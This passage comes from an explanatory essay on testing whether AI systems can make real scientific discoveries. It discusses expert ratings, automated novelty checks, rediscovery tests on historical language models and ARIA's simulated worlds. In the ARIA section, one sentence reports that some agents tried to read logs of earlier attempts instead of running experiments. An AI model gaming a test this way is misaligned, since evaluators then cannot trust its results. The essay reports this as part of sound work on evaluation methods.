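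The results from the autumn fall outside the three years, but the same thresholds apply to them. For the "widely cited paper" threshold, a citation should count only if the later work uses an idea from the proof, not just the fact that the theorem is true. Hundreds of papers already explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and later papers like them will cite the proof whether or not anyone learns anything from it. If a field has 1,000 active researchers, 100 of them would have to use an idea from the proof in their own work. Pace's three-year span, counted from the announcement, would end in November 2029 for the ideas in the Riemann proof.

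TsviBT's stricter bar required a model to make concepts about as good as a human scientist's, about as often. OpenAI's model produces results faster than any human mathematician, but nobody knows how many new concepts it has produced. In the imaginary field described earlier, one widely adopted concept took 250 years of a researcher's work, so a single one among the 372 groups of results would put the model far ahead of an average researcher, though not ahead of mathematicians as a whole, who also introduce such concepts every few years. TsviBT's 2025 version of the bar for mathematics also requires a model to find many concepts on its own. Alpöge steered Claude, and OpenAI's staff passed ideas between their agents, so neither of the two most famous proofs would clearly qualify even if it turned out to contain a concept as useful as curvature.

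## Can experts recognise a valuable new idea when they first read it?

It may take years to find out whether number theorists use any idea from the Riemann proof. Researchers who want to compare an AI's ideas with people's therefore usually ask experts to read and rate the ideas. This takes only weeks, and it works even for ideas nobody publishes. But ratings can replace the adoption test only if the ideas experts rate highly are the ones specialists go on to use.

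### Rating ideas blind

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from experts in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Every idea had to be about prompting, which means changing a model's instructions to get better results. Most such ideas are proposals for techniques and experiments rather than new concepts, but judging them raises the same difficulty.

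Forty-nine researchers each chose one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving mathematical reasoning, and had ten days to write up one idea. They received $300, and the five with the highest ratings received another $1,000. The model supplied one idea on the same topic for each human idea.

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old. It looked up relevant papers, then wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic. A program removed near-duplicates, leaving only about 5%, or about 200 ideas per topic. Claude then compared these in pairs, as in a chess tournament, and the winners went to the reviewers. For a third group of ideas, Chenglei Si picked the best of the model's ideas himself. Only 17 of his 49 choices were also tournament winners.

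All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style, so that reviewers couldn't recognise the AI by its writing. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the AI's were right half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

The experts rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones. They also rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to establish that difference.

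This was a careful study, but it compared one idea from each person with ideas selected from 28,000 that a model generated, so we can't learn much from it about how often the model's ideas are good. The experts may also not have submitted their best ideas, because a researcher with a very good idea has a reason to save it for a paper.

### Carrying out the ideas

In a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received one idea, chosen at random from their preferred topics, and could adjust details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on the results. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

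| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 ideas this could easily be chance. The human lead becomes significant on most measures if we count each of the 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about whether AI ideas are worse in general. The study shows that the AI's early lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

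Researchers spent less time on the AI's ideas than on the human ones (94 hours against 113), so they might have done a worse job on them. This probably doesn't explain much of the drop, because reviewers gave both sets of projects nearly the same scores for code quality and for sticking to the original idea.

The fall in novelty scores suggests that at least one set reflected something besides novelty, since running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Reviewers who saw disappointing results may have marked the project down on everything. Or the first reviewers may have mistaken an elaborate description for a new idea, while the second group could see what the method actually did.

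The tournament may also have widened the gap. It selected ideas that looked good on paper, and in a pool of 200 some ideas will look good mainly because their faults are hard to see. Carrying out a random sample of the AI's ideas would show how much of the gap comes from this selection.

### Looking for borrowed ideas

An idea can also seem new because the reader hasn't seen the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents, rather than rate the documents' novelty.

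The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) paraphrased an earlier method step by step or borrowed significantly from existing work. None of the 12 acknowledged their sources, and plagiarism software didn't detect the copying. With only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 37%. Whether that rate is high depends on how many human proposals experts would flag in the same search.

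These results suggest that a novelty rating depends heavily on the instructions. A reviewer can give a score out of ten based on an impression, but can't find the closest earlier paper that way. Anyone who uses ratings to judge an AI should probably ask reviewers to find that paper before they give a score.

### Scientists judging ideas based on their own papers

A paper's authors usually know the work behind it best. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked authors to judge AI hypotheses derived from their own papers.

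The study used 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. For each one, a language model extracted the question and the background but left out the researchers' answer. In one example, the question was why people repay small loans more reliably when a whole group is liable for each member's debt, and the researchers' answer was that members watch and pressure one another. Twenty-six models then proposed their own answers. Five were reasoning models and two could search the web, but all 26 date from 2025 or earlier.

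Bao and colleagues invited about 112,000 authors to rate hypotheses. Only 6,749 (6%) took part, though they were similar to the others in age, publications, citations and previous use of AI. Each author received five hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt the idea. The study produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

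The average ratings were near the middle of the scale and lowest in social science. The participating authors rated only AI hypotheses, so the study doesn't show whether human ideas would have done better. It also measured which ideas they said they would adopt, and they may never use most of them.

Authors cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. When the same author judged several ideas, each extra point for probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness to pursue the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. By these figures, an author would be less willing to pursue an idea that seemed three points more novel but two points less probable, because 3 × 0.12 − 2 × 0.31 = −0.26. Favouring probable ideas is a sensible way to choose a near-term experiment, but it counts against the new and seemingly less probable ideas that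 the adoption test is meant to find.

Authors also favoured ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues used a program to score how similar two texts were in meaning, with 1 for a match. When an AI hypothesis was 0.1 closer to the author's own, the author rated it about 0.3 points less novel, 0.3 more probable and 0.2 more feasible. Even among ideas with the same ratings, the author was 0.13 points more willing to adopt the closer one.

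Bao and colleagues compare coefficients in different units when they call resemblance the strongest single driver of willingness. The coefficient of 1.28 for resemblance is for moving from 0 to 1 on its scale, while the 0.31 for probability is for one point out of nine. An idea therefore gains about as much from one extra point for probability as from moving a quarter of the way along the resemblance scale. Some of the preference for resemblance may also be reasonable, because the authors had usually tested their own hypothesis already, and if it held up, a similar one is more likely to be true. Every idea in the study answered the author's own question, so the results don't show whether authors prefer ideas that extend their work to unrelated ideas.

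Senior scientists rated the quality of the ideas about the same as junior scientists did, but were less willing to adopt them. An AI's concepts might therefore spread slowly for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Bao and colleagues also found that AI models seldom proposed null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on another or that two groups don't differ. In the loan example, a null hypothesis would be that group liability makes no difference, and that groups just attract more reliable borrowers. Human authors don't propose many either, but every model proposed fewer, including the two that could search the web. Bao and colleagues think this is because scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the models' training data. This could be a serious weakness, because null results sometimes matter a great deal. For example, the failure to detect the Earth's motion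 through the ether helped prepare physicists for relativity.

### Automatic novelty checks

AI systems can produce ideas much faster than experts can read them, so most systems that automate research include a novelty check. Typically, a program finds similar papers and a language model decides whether any of them already contains the idea. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing checks and a new one, ClaimNov.

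Some of the test proposals were copies that a check should reject. To make them, Liu and colleagues took papers that appeared after March 2026, too late for the models to have seen them in training, and had Claude rewrite each one as a new proposal. The 380 copies had four levels of disguise, from a simple change of tense to a completely different starting point. For each copy, the checks could search a small collection of papers that included the original.

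Other proposals were ideas that a check should accept. Claude wrote 3,000 ideas based on papers from a 2025 conference. Liu and colleagues used 400 that had at least one contribution in common with papers published after March 2026, and none in common with the most similar earlier papers. A selection of the results:

| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Copies rejected after removing the original | Later-pursued ideas rejected |
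|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2024 study by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The checks that reject the most copies tend to reject more of the ideas that people later pursued. The third column helps explain why. Once the original is removed, nothing in the collection contains the idea, but the check from the 2024 study still rejects 359 of the 380 copies. It must be rejecting them because of papers that are merely similar.

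That check compares a proposal with the five most similar papers, one at a time, and rejects it if any of them seems to have the same problem and approach. If the language model wrongly saw a match in 20% of these comparisons, independently, the check would reject 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of new ideas. Ideas that people soon pursue are especially likely to be wrongly rejected, because they are often the obvious next step from recent work and so resemble many existing papers. But CoI-Agent's results show that a check doesn't have to make this trade-off.

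ClaimNov splits a proposal into its main claims, usually two or three, and classifies each as a problem, method, resource or result. It then looks for earlier claims of the same type and rates how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete). These ratings become numbers from 0 to 1, and the closest match counts most, with half as much weight for each one after it. If the three closest matches to a method score 5, 3 and 1, the coverage is

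(1 × 1 + ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0) / (1 + ½ + ¼) ≈ 0.71,

so the method's novelty is 0.29. Suppose the proposal also poses a problem with a novelty of 0.90. Problems have twice the weight of methods, so the proposal as a whole scores (2 × 0.90 + 0.29)/3 ≈ 0.70. A stronger language model then reads the list of claims and matches and makes the final decision.

With this approach, a proposal can contain something old and still pass. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding one borrowed contribution to each of 100 ideas they considered new. ClaimNov accepted 91 of these ideas, and CoI-Agent accepted 76. ClaimNov's final judge rejected 1.5% of the ideas that were later pursued when given the list of claims, and 11.8% when given summaries of similar papers instead. ClaimNov is less good at finding the sources of borrowed contributions, and ranked the right paper first for only 25 of the 100.

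The 1.5% is also less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues used ClaimNov, which relies on a language model, to decide which ideas were new. When people checked 45 of the later-pursued ideas that it had accepted, they agreed that 28 were new but thought earlier papers already contained the other 17. In another group, a version of ClaimNov rejected only one of the nine ideas that people judged to be already done. ClaimNov seems good at catching disguised copies but worse at catching ideas that a model repeats without copying any one text. The later-pursued ideas aren't necessarily valuable either, because an idea counted as pursued if just one later paper made a similar contribution.

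### How far raters agree

Experts often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. Bao and colleagues analysed reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When one set of scores favoured one paper over another, a second set agreed only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. (Different people usually reviewed the two papers. Two people who had both read both papers would probably agree more often.)

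If scores follow a bell curve, the rate of agreement depends on the correlation r between two reviewers' scores:

agreement = ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

The human reviewers' agreement of 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Bao and colleagues report that AI judges agreed about as weakly with the authors who rated the hypotheses, with correlations of up to 0.35. The comparison is rough because the reviewers were scoring whole papers, many of them in computer science.

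AI judges seem to be better at comparing ideas than at scoring them. When three AI judges scored hypotheses one at a time, they gave the higher score to the one that the author thought more novel in only 30–43% of pairs. This is worse than chance, probably because the judges often gave both hypotheses the same score. When Bao and colleagues asked them directly which hypothesis was more novel, they agreed with the author 53–61% of the time, although rewording the question could change the answer.

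Other studies fit this pattern. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score 513 accepted and 513 rejected conference papers, matched for soundness and presentation. The accepted papers averaged 2.84 and the rejected papers 2.85. Judgments of the same work were consistent across three runs only 40% of the time. In the 2024 study, by contrast, Claude picked the accepted paper in 71% of pairs. That task was easier because the papers weren't matched, and Claude may have seen some of the decisions in its training data.

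Bao and colleagues found that training a small model on the authors' ratings helped it predict which of two hypotheses an author would find more novel. The trained model was right for 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. But a model that learns scientists' tastes also learns their biases, and these ratings don't record which ideas anyone used.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. Testing the AI directly with word-association puzzles isn't a good alternative, since Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* that no single such test predicts every kind of creative achievement.

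### What a first rating predicts

Using more raters reduces the effect of disagreement. If single ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k raters correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is 0.84 for groups of ten when r is 0.34. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the raters share. In the execution study, the AI's ideas lost nearly two points for effectiveness on average. Individual disagreements should mostly cancel out over 24 ideas, so the first reviewers were probably too optimistic about the AI's ideas as a group.

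The experts weren't too optimistic about the human ideas, whose average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed after the ideas were carried out. But they weren't good at predicting which ideas would turn out best. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after execution. Among the AI's ideas, those rated most exciting beforehand tended to be among the less exciting afterwards.

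Some of this weakness must be noise. Each idea had about two reviews before execution and four afterwards. If those reviewers agreed as little as the conference reviewers did, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.6. A sample of 24 ideas is also too small to rule out a moderate relationship. So first ratings may help predict how an idea will turn out, but the evidence that they do is poor.

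A good review after 100 hours of work also doesn't show that other researchers will adopt an idea. Several participants in the execution study developed their projects into papers, and Si and colleagues have released all their data, so in a few years somebody could check whether other researchers used the ideas with the highest first ratings. Forty-three ideas probably won't be enough, because most ideas never spread, whoever had them. A proper test would need first ratings for thousands of ideas, including the ones reviewers disliked, and a count of how many people were using each idea five or ten years later.

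## Can an AI rediscover a breakthrough that was kept out of its training data?

A *rediscovery test* withholds a known breakthrough from an AI and checks whether the AI reaches it by itself. Physicists have had more than a century to evaluate relativity, for example, so if an AI works it out without having encountered it, nobody has to rate the idea or wait ten years to see who uses it.

Programs were rediscovering scientific laws long before language models existed. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes one of the best known, BACON, which looked for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. Suppose it receives each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the length of its year, P, with both set to 1 for the Earth. D and P rise together, so the program divides one by the other. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets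 D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

This is Kepler's third law. But somebody had already picked out distance and period from everything astronomers had recorded, which left only a few steps of arithmetic. For this reason, Krenn and colleagues doubt that rediscovery shows a machine can contribute new understanding. The machine's makers know what they are looking for and may unintentionally build part of the answer into the program or the data.

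More recent programs start with less help. The program in *AI-Newton* (2025) defines its own concepts from noisy data on mechanical experiments and uses them to recover Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. People still chose the experiments. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposes a harder task, in which an AI can look up the position of any object in the night sky at any moment and has to work out that the planets orbit the Sun.

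### The Einstein Test

The most detailed proposal comes from Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*. They presented it as a way to tell whether an AI might become superintelligent. In May 2026, together with the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone, they published a shorter version that makes a more modest claim, to test whether an AI can produce transformative science. It works as follows:

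1. The developers submit their system and its training procedure before they know which breakthrough it will face.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough.
3. The committee assembles the knowledge available before the breakthrough, and the system trains on nothing else.
4. The testers pose the problems that scientists of the time couldn't solve, without pointing towards the solution.
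5. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the result.
6. The system works until it gives an answer or declares that it can't find one. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical breakthrough, or goes beyond it.

Submitting the system first is meant to stop developers from tailoring it to one discovery. But a developer could still prepare for the twenty most likely choices, because few breakthroughs are as famous as relativity. Benrimoh and colleagues narrow the choice further by preferring physics and mathematics, where it is easier to show that two answers are equivalent.

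Equivalence is hard to judge even in physics. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest, as an example, testing whether a system given everything known before Einstein's 1905 paper could arrive at special relativity. That knowledge includes Lorentz's equations, so the system could produce something formally equivalent to relativity while still treating local time as a fiction, as Lorentz did. The judges would also need to ask the system what its equations mean.

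Benrimoh and colleagues also suggest giving partial credit according to how closely a system predicts some quantity, such as an orbit, but this could reward the wrong idea. The point at which Mercury comes nearest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1913 an unfinished version of Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted only 18. Astronomers who blamed an undiscovered planet could choose its mass and orbit to give exactly 43, so they would have scored 100% to Einstein's 42%.

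### Relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed his own version of this test at an AI congress in New Delhi in February 2026. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he would give a machine all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. He predicts that an AI will pass within the next decade.

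The choice of year matters a great deal. General relativity started from a coincidence, which the physicist Adam Brown explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Brown*. How strongly an object resists a push depends on its inertial mass, m, and how strongly gravity pulls on it depends on its gravitational mass, M. In a gravitational field of strength g, the object's acceleration is

a = (M/m)g.

Everything falls at the same rate, so M/m must be the same for everything. Newton's theory gives no reason for this. In 1907 Einstein had what he called his happiest thought, that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. That year he published the principle he drew from it, that no experiment in a small enough region can distinguish gravity from acceleration. The training data of a machine given all human knowledge up to 1911 would therefore include Einstein's starting point.

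It would still have to get from there to curved space-time and the equations that govern it. That took Einstein eight years, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, so it would be a remarkable achievement for a machine. But the machine would not have had to find the theory's starting assumptions, which Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind considers out of reach for language models. Zahavy concedes that a model could probably derive the theory once it had them, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. To test whether a model could find the assumptions itself, its training text would have to stop before Einstein's 1907 paper.

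### Models that have read only old books

Either version requires a *historical model*, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. The makers of these models often call them vintage models. Several now exist, but all are small and weak by current standards.

The best known is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In April, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described it in *Introducing talkie* as the largest they were aware of. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases published before 1931.

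Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained only on text from before 1900. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) mentions his project, Machina Mirabilis, as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. The earlier cutoff makes the task much harder, because the model would have to discover special relativity before it could start on general relativity.

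The date of a third model, TypewriterLM, is closer to the one Hassabis chose. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They also gave several models a standard set of difficult multiple-choice questions from school science:

| Model | Latest text | Parameters (billions) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
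| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 | 51.6% |

Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The comparison is a little unfair to the historical models, since some questions assume modern knowledge. When Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a modern model of the same design, removing such questions from tests of knowledge roughly halved the gap between them. But a model that does no better than guessing at school science won't discover relativity, and its failure would be almost no evidence about whether a stronger model could.

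Levine and colleagues raise the possibility of testing historical models on later inventions and discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a 1935 helicopter patent and the 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers. They report no such test of talkie. Relativity is too early to use as a test, because talkie's training data covers it.

Levine and colleagues tested general ability, how improbable the model rated descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, and whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to write computer programs from a few examples. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers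 think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Changing one character is weak evidence of that, although talkie couldn't have copied the answer from its training text.

### Too little old text

Larger historical models will be better, but the supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The models that solved famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026 are far more capable than either, so a historical model built from text alone is likely to stay years behind the systems that people want to test.

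Much of the old text is also in poor condition because software makes many mistakes when it converts scanned pages into characters. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary conversions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained with the same amount of computing on text typed out by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%.

Relativity poses an additional problem because Einstein, Lorentz and Hermann Minkowski published much of the relevant work in German, and Henri Poincaré wrote in French, while these three historical models were trained mainly or only on English. Physics also makes up very little of their training text. The Royal Society's scientific papers account for 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, though the books it was trained on include some science too. Levine and colleagues plan to add other languages to talkie.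 *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a historical model in Classical Chinese, but that model is intended for research on historical language and on cutoffs.

Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that a system might fail with the data available in 1905 and still make breakthroughs with today's. But they expect at least some of the systems that become superintelligent to pass, because human brains need far less text than any language model. That may be true of some future design, but present language models need enormous amounts of text, so the lack of it is a serious obstacle for them.

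### Later knowledge leaking in

*Contamination* occurs when the training data or the prompt contains the answer that a test is meant to withhold. A cutoff date should prevent this without anyone having to decide which related ideas to delete, as TsviBT's experiment with angular momentum would require. But old collections contain a surprising amount of new text, because libraries record the wrong date for some books and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones.

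Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms but still found leaks of later information. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could identify Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. The full version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, all of which came after its cutoff.

Even a very good filter might let through enough modern text to reveal the breakthrough. If one token in a million is modern, talkie's 260 billion tokens include 260,000 modern ones, or roughly 200,000 words, which is much longer than Einstein's popular book on relativity. A model of this size may not memorize a passage it has seen only once or twice, but a famous theory is likely to turn up in many introductions and footnotes.

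Later stages of development can also let in modern ideas. The best current software for reading scanned pages uses AI, and Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into old books. They also used Claude to judge talkie's answers during conversation training, and admit that this inevitably influenced talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues set stricter rules when they trained TypewriterLM to follow instructions. Every example answer had to come from a passage written before 1913 and use only words from that passage, apart from a short list of common ones.

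Luo and colleagues checked whether cutoffs had worked by measuring the probability each model assigned to 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff, while a modern model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. This suggests that the cutoffs mostly work, but an average over thousands of events can't rule out that an account of one particular idea got into the training data. Before a test on relativity, organisers should also search the training text for the theory's vocabulary and ask the model about later physics.

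### Questions that give away the answer

Even if the training text contains no trace of the breakthrough, the testers know the answer, and their questions could reveal it. Benrimoh and colleagues therefore want historians of science to recover the questions that motivated the discoverers before they knew what they would find.

Their own suggested question, which asks the system to explain time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks), shows how difficult this is. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. Relativity predicted it, and experiments didn't confirm it directly until 1938. The system would therefore learn the strangest part of the theory from the question.

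A fairer question could use the puzzle that opens Einstein's paper. The same current flows whether a magnet moves towards a coil of wire or the coil moves towards the magnet, but the physics of the time explained the two cases differently. Physicists knew this, but hardly any of them thought it mattered. Even this question therefore includes a hint, because it singles out one of many familiar facts as worth attention.

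A question that mentions the relevant facts gives away more when the system would otherwise have had many others to consider. If a physicist of 1904 could list 50 unexplained or awkward facts, there would be 19,600 ways to choose three of them, and a question that mentions the right three removes the need to choose. A harder but fairer test would give the system the whole list, including Mercury's orbit, the energy of radium and the colours of hot objects, and ask which items it would work on and why.

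### Problems known to have answers

The question also reveals that there is something to find, an assurance Einstein didn't have during the eight years he spent on gravity. Benrimoh and colleagues want to avoid giving the system even the impression that there is a specific answer, and they want it to be able to give up. But a capable system may still guess that it is taking a test, and therefore that someone has already solved the problem.

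Organisers could deal with this by mixing in problems that needed no breakthrough. In the nineteenth century, Uranus and Mercury were both slightly out of their predicted positions. Astronomers proposed an unknown planet to explain Uranus's position, and found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, naming the planet Vulcan, but it didn't exist. A system that proposed new physics for both planets would be right about Mercury and wrong about Uranus. If a test had ten such problems, two of which needed new physics, and counted only successes, a system that proposed new physics every time would get full marks despite eight false alarms.

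### Removing the terminology

Since historical models are so weak, some researchers test modern models and try to stop them from recognising the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and ask models to reconstruct the solution. This takes few resources and works with the strongest models.

The weakness of disguising a known theory as a puzzle is that a modern model may still recognise it. For example, a puzzle could describe two messengers who pass each other, always measure the same speed for the same signal, and want to agree on what "at the same moment" means. It contains no technical terms, but anyone who has studied relativity would recognise it. The better automatic novelty checks detected most disguised copies of papers, though they could look up the originals. A puzzle that hid the theory from a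 model completely might also leave out information needed to solve it.

Using recent problems reduces the risk that models have already read the solutions. *AInstein* (2025) takes its problems from submissions to the 2025 and 2026 editions of a leading machine-learning conference, some of which probably appeared too late for the models to have read. Twenty AI researchers took part in the evaluation, but nobody ran experiments to see whether the models' solutions work, so it has the same limitation as expert ratings of untested ideas.

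### Invented worlds

Researchers can also keep an answer out of training data by inventing it. In June 2026, ARIA, a British agency that funds research, described such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* ARIA's staff built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each follows about five rules that differ from those on Earth, and ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

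A system called Albert explores each world with three to six simulated instruments. It consists of several agents that run on the same language model. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another picks the most useful hypothesis to test, and a third carries out the experiment. They repeat this for up to 24 hours and then submit a theory. Two language models count how many of the world's rules the theory contains, and people have checked many of the counts.

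GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five. If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. ARIA saw a significant improvement over the preceding six months, and stronger models have appeared since.

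These scores are generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a 40% chance of finding each of five rules in a single run would find two on average, but about 2.9 in its best run of three. ARIA also didn't deduct points for wrong rules, so a theory that lists many guesses could score as well as one that is entirely correct.

Still, the test lets the strongest systems investigate something that nobody has written about, which isn't yet possible with historical models. But contamination was a problem here too. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to separate the runs.

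It's less clear whether Albert needs any new concepts. The instruments already determine which quantities it can measure, and a rule connecting two of those quantities may need no new idea, as with BACON's two columns. A better test of concept formation would use a world with a law that is simple when written with a quantity no instrument measures directly, and much more complicated without it. The score would then depend on whether the system introduced that quantity and used it to predict the results of new experiments.

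### Unpublished findings

A fourth method uses discoveries that scientists have made but not yet published. The best-known case involves Google's AI co-scientist, a system announced in February 2025 in which several agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the co-scientist a question that his group had already answered. Some viruses infect bacteria, and each has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Penadés studies pieces of bacterial DNA that build their own heads but no tails. Identical pieces occur in very different species, and his group had spent about a decade finding out how they get there. The group found that the pieces pick up tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria. Given only a short introduction and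 the question, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first within two days.

No published paper contained the whole answer, but a large part of it had been published. In 2023 the same group had reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the co-scientist had access to that paper. The researchers had thought that the pieces could take tails only from viruses inside the same cell. The co-scientist still had to drop that restriction and recognize that tails from elsewhere would let the pieces reach other species. Penadés has said that everything had already been published, but in separate bits, and that the system put the bits together.

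People disagree about how impressive that is. Joining published facts can be valuable. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, when no paper had linked the two. Penadés's group had worked with this material for years without making the connection, so the last step can't have been entirely obvious. There is still no comparison with people. Researchers could give the same introduction and papers to twenty microbiologists who hadn't heard the result, and count how many ranked this explanation first.

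The public mostly hears about the successes in these tests, as it does with AI's attempts at open mathematical problems. An unpublished finding can also be used as a test only once, because after publication it becomes training data. A consortium of laboratories could register a few hundred unpublished findings in sealed files, run several systems on all of them, and publish every result.

### Asking for something nobody knows

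In a *prospective test*, an AI tries to make a discovery that nobody has made, under conditions recorded beforehand. Benrimoh and colleagues propose one as a second phase for systems that have already rediscovered old breakthroughs. These systems would receive everything now known and a series of open problems, first in mathematics and physics and later in fields such as medicine.

The answer can't be in the training data, because it doesn't exist yet, and the organisers can't hint at what they don't know. (They might still have heard that somebody has an answer, as OpenAI's staff had with Navier–Stokes.) An incapable system is therefore much less likely to pass by accident. But a capable system may also fail, since the chosen problem could be too hard for anyone. With some made-up but plausible figures:

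| | Rediscovery test | Prospective test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable system passes | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that an incapable system passes | 20% | 1% |
| Effect of a pass on the odds that the system is capable | 3 times higher | 30 times higher |
| Effect of a failure on those odds | 2 times lower | 1.4 times lower |

Passing the prospective test is ten times stronger evidence than passing the rediscovery test. But failing the prospective test is weaker evidence than failing the rediscovery test, so the rediscovery test is still useful for finding out what a system can't do, provided the system is strong enough for its failure to be informative.

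Prospective tests are slow because someone has to find out whether the answer is right. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses general relativity to contrast explaining a known result with predicting a new one. Einstein's theory gave the right figure for the anomalous shift in Mercury's orbit without any adjustment, but astronomers had known that figure for decades. Physicists were more impressed by the prediction that starlight passing the Sun should bend twice as much as a Newtonian calculation implied. Astronomers did not test it until the eclipse of 1919, and later observations with better instruments had to confirm the result.

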